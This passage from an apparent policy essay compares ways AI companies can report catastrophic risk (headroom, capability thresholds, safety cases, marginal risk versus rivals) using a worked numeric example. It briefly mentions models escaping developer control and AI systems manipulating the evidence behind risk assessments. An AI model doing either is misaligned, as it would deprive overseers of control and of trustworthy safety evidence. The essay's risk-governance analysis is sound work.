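| Safety case | Whether the evidence supports a claim that a system is safe enough in a particular setting | Any relevant evidence, arranged under explicit claims | It leaves out dangers nobody thought of |
| Marginal risk compared with rivals | How much risk a model adds to what rivals' models already create | Tests of the company's models and detailed knowledge of its rivals' | It falls when rivals become more dangerous |

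Capability thresholds can be too strict as well as too loose. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies setting them mostly asked whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe, not how likely this was. This can overstate the risk if attackers have no access to the model or society has strengthened its defences. Someone with excellent instructions for a biological weapon still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends using its common threshold mainly to decide when to investigate further or add safeguards. The threshold is less suitable as the basis for a headline measure, because once a model has passed it, the distance to it no longer helps a reader judge how well the company is controlling the danger.

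A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a specific setting. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals for AI safety cases to show that the probability of a catastrophe stays below an acceptable threshold while a model is in use. Such a safety case would complement headroom. The company would have to show that its risk stays below its declared tolerance, and its argument would give readers reasons to believe the risk estimate.

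Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes how such an argument could develop for misaligned models. At first, it can be fairly simple, relying on the models being unable to do serious damage. As that claim becomes harder to defend, developers would probably have to add evidence about access restrictions, monitoring and whether the models tend to deceive people.

An argument of this kind can include evidence that nobody knows how to convert into a probability, which is an advantage over headroom. But its conclusion is usually that the system is or isn't safe enough, so a reader may not notice when a company that used to pass comfortably now barely passes.

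Ziosi and colleagues also point out that engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies, and that they are less useful when the dangers are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A polished argument could then create a false sense of safety. Anthropic warns that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, they could manipulate the evidence, so developers would have to examine it with that possibility in mind. Manipulated evidence would make a headroom figure as unreliable as a safety case.

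### What marginal risk leaves out

Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general. It is often easier to measure than total risk, because researchers can compare what people achieve with and without a model even if they can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe. They are concerned about companies that use competitors' models as the baseline. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six of these referred to this kind of comparison, explicitly or implicitly.

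The reasoning is that if a dangerous model is already available without safeguards, a second company achieves little by keeping its own. To justify relaxing them, the company would have to establish that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk. It could easily get the first two wrong, because the rival may have exaggerated the model's abilities in public or kept some safeguards secret. Either mistake would make the company too willing to relax its safeguards.

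Even with perfect information about the rival, total misuse risk stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, because two models may have different strengths.

The reasoning works even less well for loss of control, because a rival's model doesn't make the company's own any less likely to escape its developer's control. If each model has an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is almost 2 per cent.

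Williams and colleagues use an analogy to show that every party's marginal risk can be zero even when the harm is severe. A worker is employed at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner can correctly say that the worker would have become ill anyway, because the other four also failed to protect him. Some courts would still hold all five liable. If five AI companies each reported zero marginal risk on the same reasoning, a reader could add up their reports and conclude that there was no danger.

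### All four measures in one case

Suppose a company accepts at most a 10 in 100,000 chance a year that its model contributes to a catastrophe. The company's capability threshold is a score of 60 per cent on a test of dangerous abilities, and the model scores 40 per cent. Without safeguards, attackers using the model would create a risk of 20 in 100,000 a year. The safeguards remove 80 per cent of that risk, leaving 4 in 100,000. No rival yet has a comparable model.

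The company then releases a more capable version, which scores 55 per cent and would create a risk of 60 in 100,000 without safeguards. Next, it improves the safeguards so that they remove 95 per cent of the risk. A rival then releases a similar model with no safeguards, and half the attackers switch to it immediately. The others try the company's model first and turn to the rival's if the safeguards stop them. In the last row of the table, the company responds by removing its own safeguards.

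| Event | Total risk per year | Headroom | Distance to threshold | Safety case for a risk below 1 in 10,000 | Marginal risk compared with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 4 in 100,000 | 2.5 | 20 points | Succeeds | 4 in 100,000 |
| Model becomes more capable | 12 in 100,000 | 0.8 | 5 points | Fails | 12 in 100,000 |
| Safeguards improve | 3 in 100,000 | 3.3 | 5 points | Succeeds because of the safeguards | 3 in 100,000 |
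| Rival releases its model | 60 in 100,000 | 6.7 | 5 points | Succeeds | Zero |
| Company removes its safeguards | 60 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 5 points | Fails | Zero |

The distance to the threshold changes when the model becomes more capable, but not when the safeguards improve or disappear. Marginal risk reflects both early changes correctly. It falls to zero after the rival's release and stays at zero even when the company removes every safeguard. This result depends on the conditions assumed about attackers. If attackers could raise their chances by a tenth by using both unprotected models together, the company's decision to remove its safeguards would add a risk of 6 in 100,000, more than half its tolerance.

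The safety case fails when it should. But a reader who saw only its conclusion wouldn't know that the risk was lower after the safeguards improved than at the start.

Headroom is the only one of the four measures that reflects the size of both early changes and shows the danger of removing the safeguards. But it can be seriously misleading when the rival releases its model. The company's headroom doubles because half the attackers have gone elsewhere, while the total risk becomes 20 times higher. The company has done nothing wrong, but a reader could easily take its better figure to mean that the world has become safer.

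A company should publish its own headroom together with an estimate of the total risk from all developers. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's Risk Reports could already serve as a warning about the industry's overall risk.

The example also favours headroom because it assumes that the company knows its true risks. A real company might believe that its improved safeguards remove 95 per cent of the risk when they remove only 85 per cent. Before the rival's release, it would report headroom of 3.3 when the true figure was 1.1. The test score would be 55 per cent whatever the company believed about its safeguards.

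It seems best to report headroom as the main measure, use capability thresholds to trigger action, and support the risk estimate with a safety case. A company can report marginal risk on a separate line, but it shouldn't subtract a rival's risk when it calculates headroom.

### Where benefits belong

None of these four measures counts the good that a model might do. A tolerance limits the risk however large the benefits are. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) followed this principle and promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels". In version 3.4, Anthropic instead aims to ensure that its models do the world more good than harm.

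The two approaches are easier to reconcile than they seem. Koessler and colleagues argue that benefits should always count when someone sets a risk limit, and that greater benefits can justify a higher one. They interpret the common advice to ignore benefits once risk is unacceptably high as applying only when a company uses the limit. A board could therefore decide that medical advances justify a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. When it later considered a particular model, it would compare the model's risk with 1 in 10,000 and would not raise the tolerance, even if the model was especially profitable or useful.

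Including benefits in the measure could hide a rise in risk. For example, if the company divided benefits by risk and both tripled, the ratio would stay the same, although everyone exposed to the catastrophe would face three times the danger. Ziosi and colleagues also note that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety decisions with high uncertainty, and has difficulty with public goods and harms that nobody can quantify.

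A fixed limit can produce a bad decision. Suppose a model would save 10,000 lives a year through better medicine but would add a 2 in 10,000 annual chance of a catastrophe, twice the company's tolerance. If the catastrophe killed 2,000 people, the expected loss would be 0.4 lives a year, and blocking the model would seem absurd. If it killed 100 million, the expected loss would be 20,000 lives a year, twice the number saved. A tolerance for catastrophes with "more than 1,000 deaths" covers both cases, so a board would need separate estimates for much larger catastrophes before raising the limit for such a model.

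Some benefits of a company's models reduce catastrophic risk, so the company could in principle subtract them from the risk its models add. Ziosi and colleagues describe an established practice, called "globally at least equivalent", that accepts an added risk if equal or greater reductions have been achieved elsewhere. If a company's models add a risk of 5 in 100,000 but help defenders prevent cyberattacks that would have added 2 in 100,000, the company could claim a net risk of 3 in 100,000. With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, its headroom would rise from 2 to 3.3.

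Anthropic's argument for staying at the front of the industry, so that it can continue its safety research, is partly a claim that its work reduces catastrophic risk. Such a reduction is even harder to verify than the risk a company creates, since it depends on what other people would have done without the company. A company should calculate its headroom without subtracting the claimed reduction from its risk, and list that reduction separately with the evidence for it.
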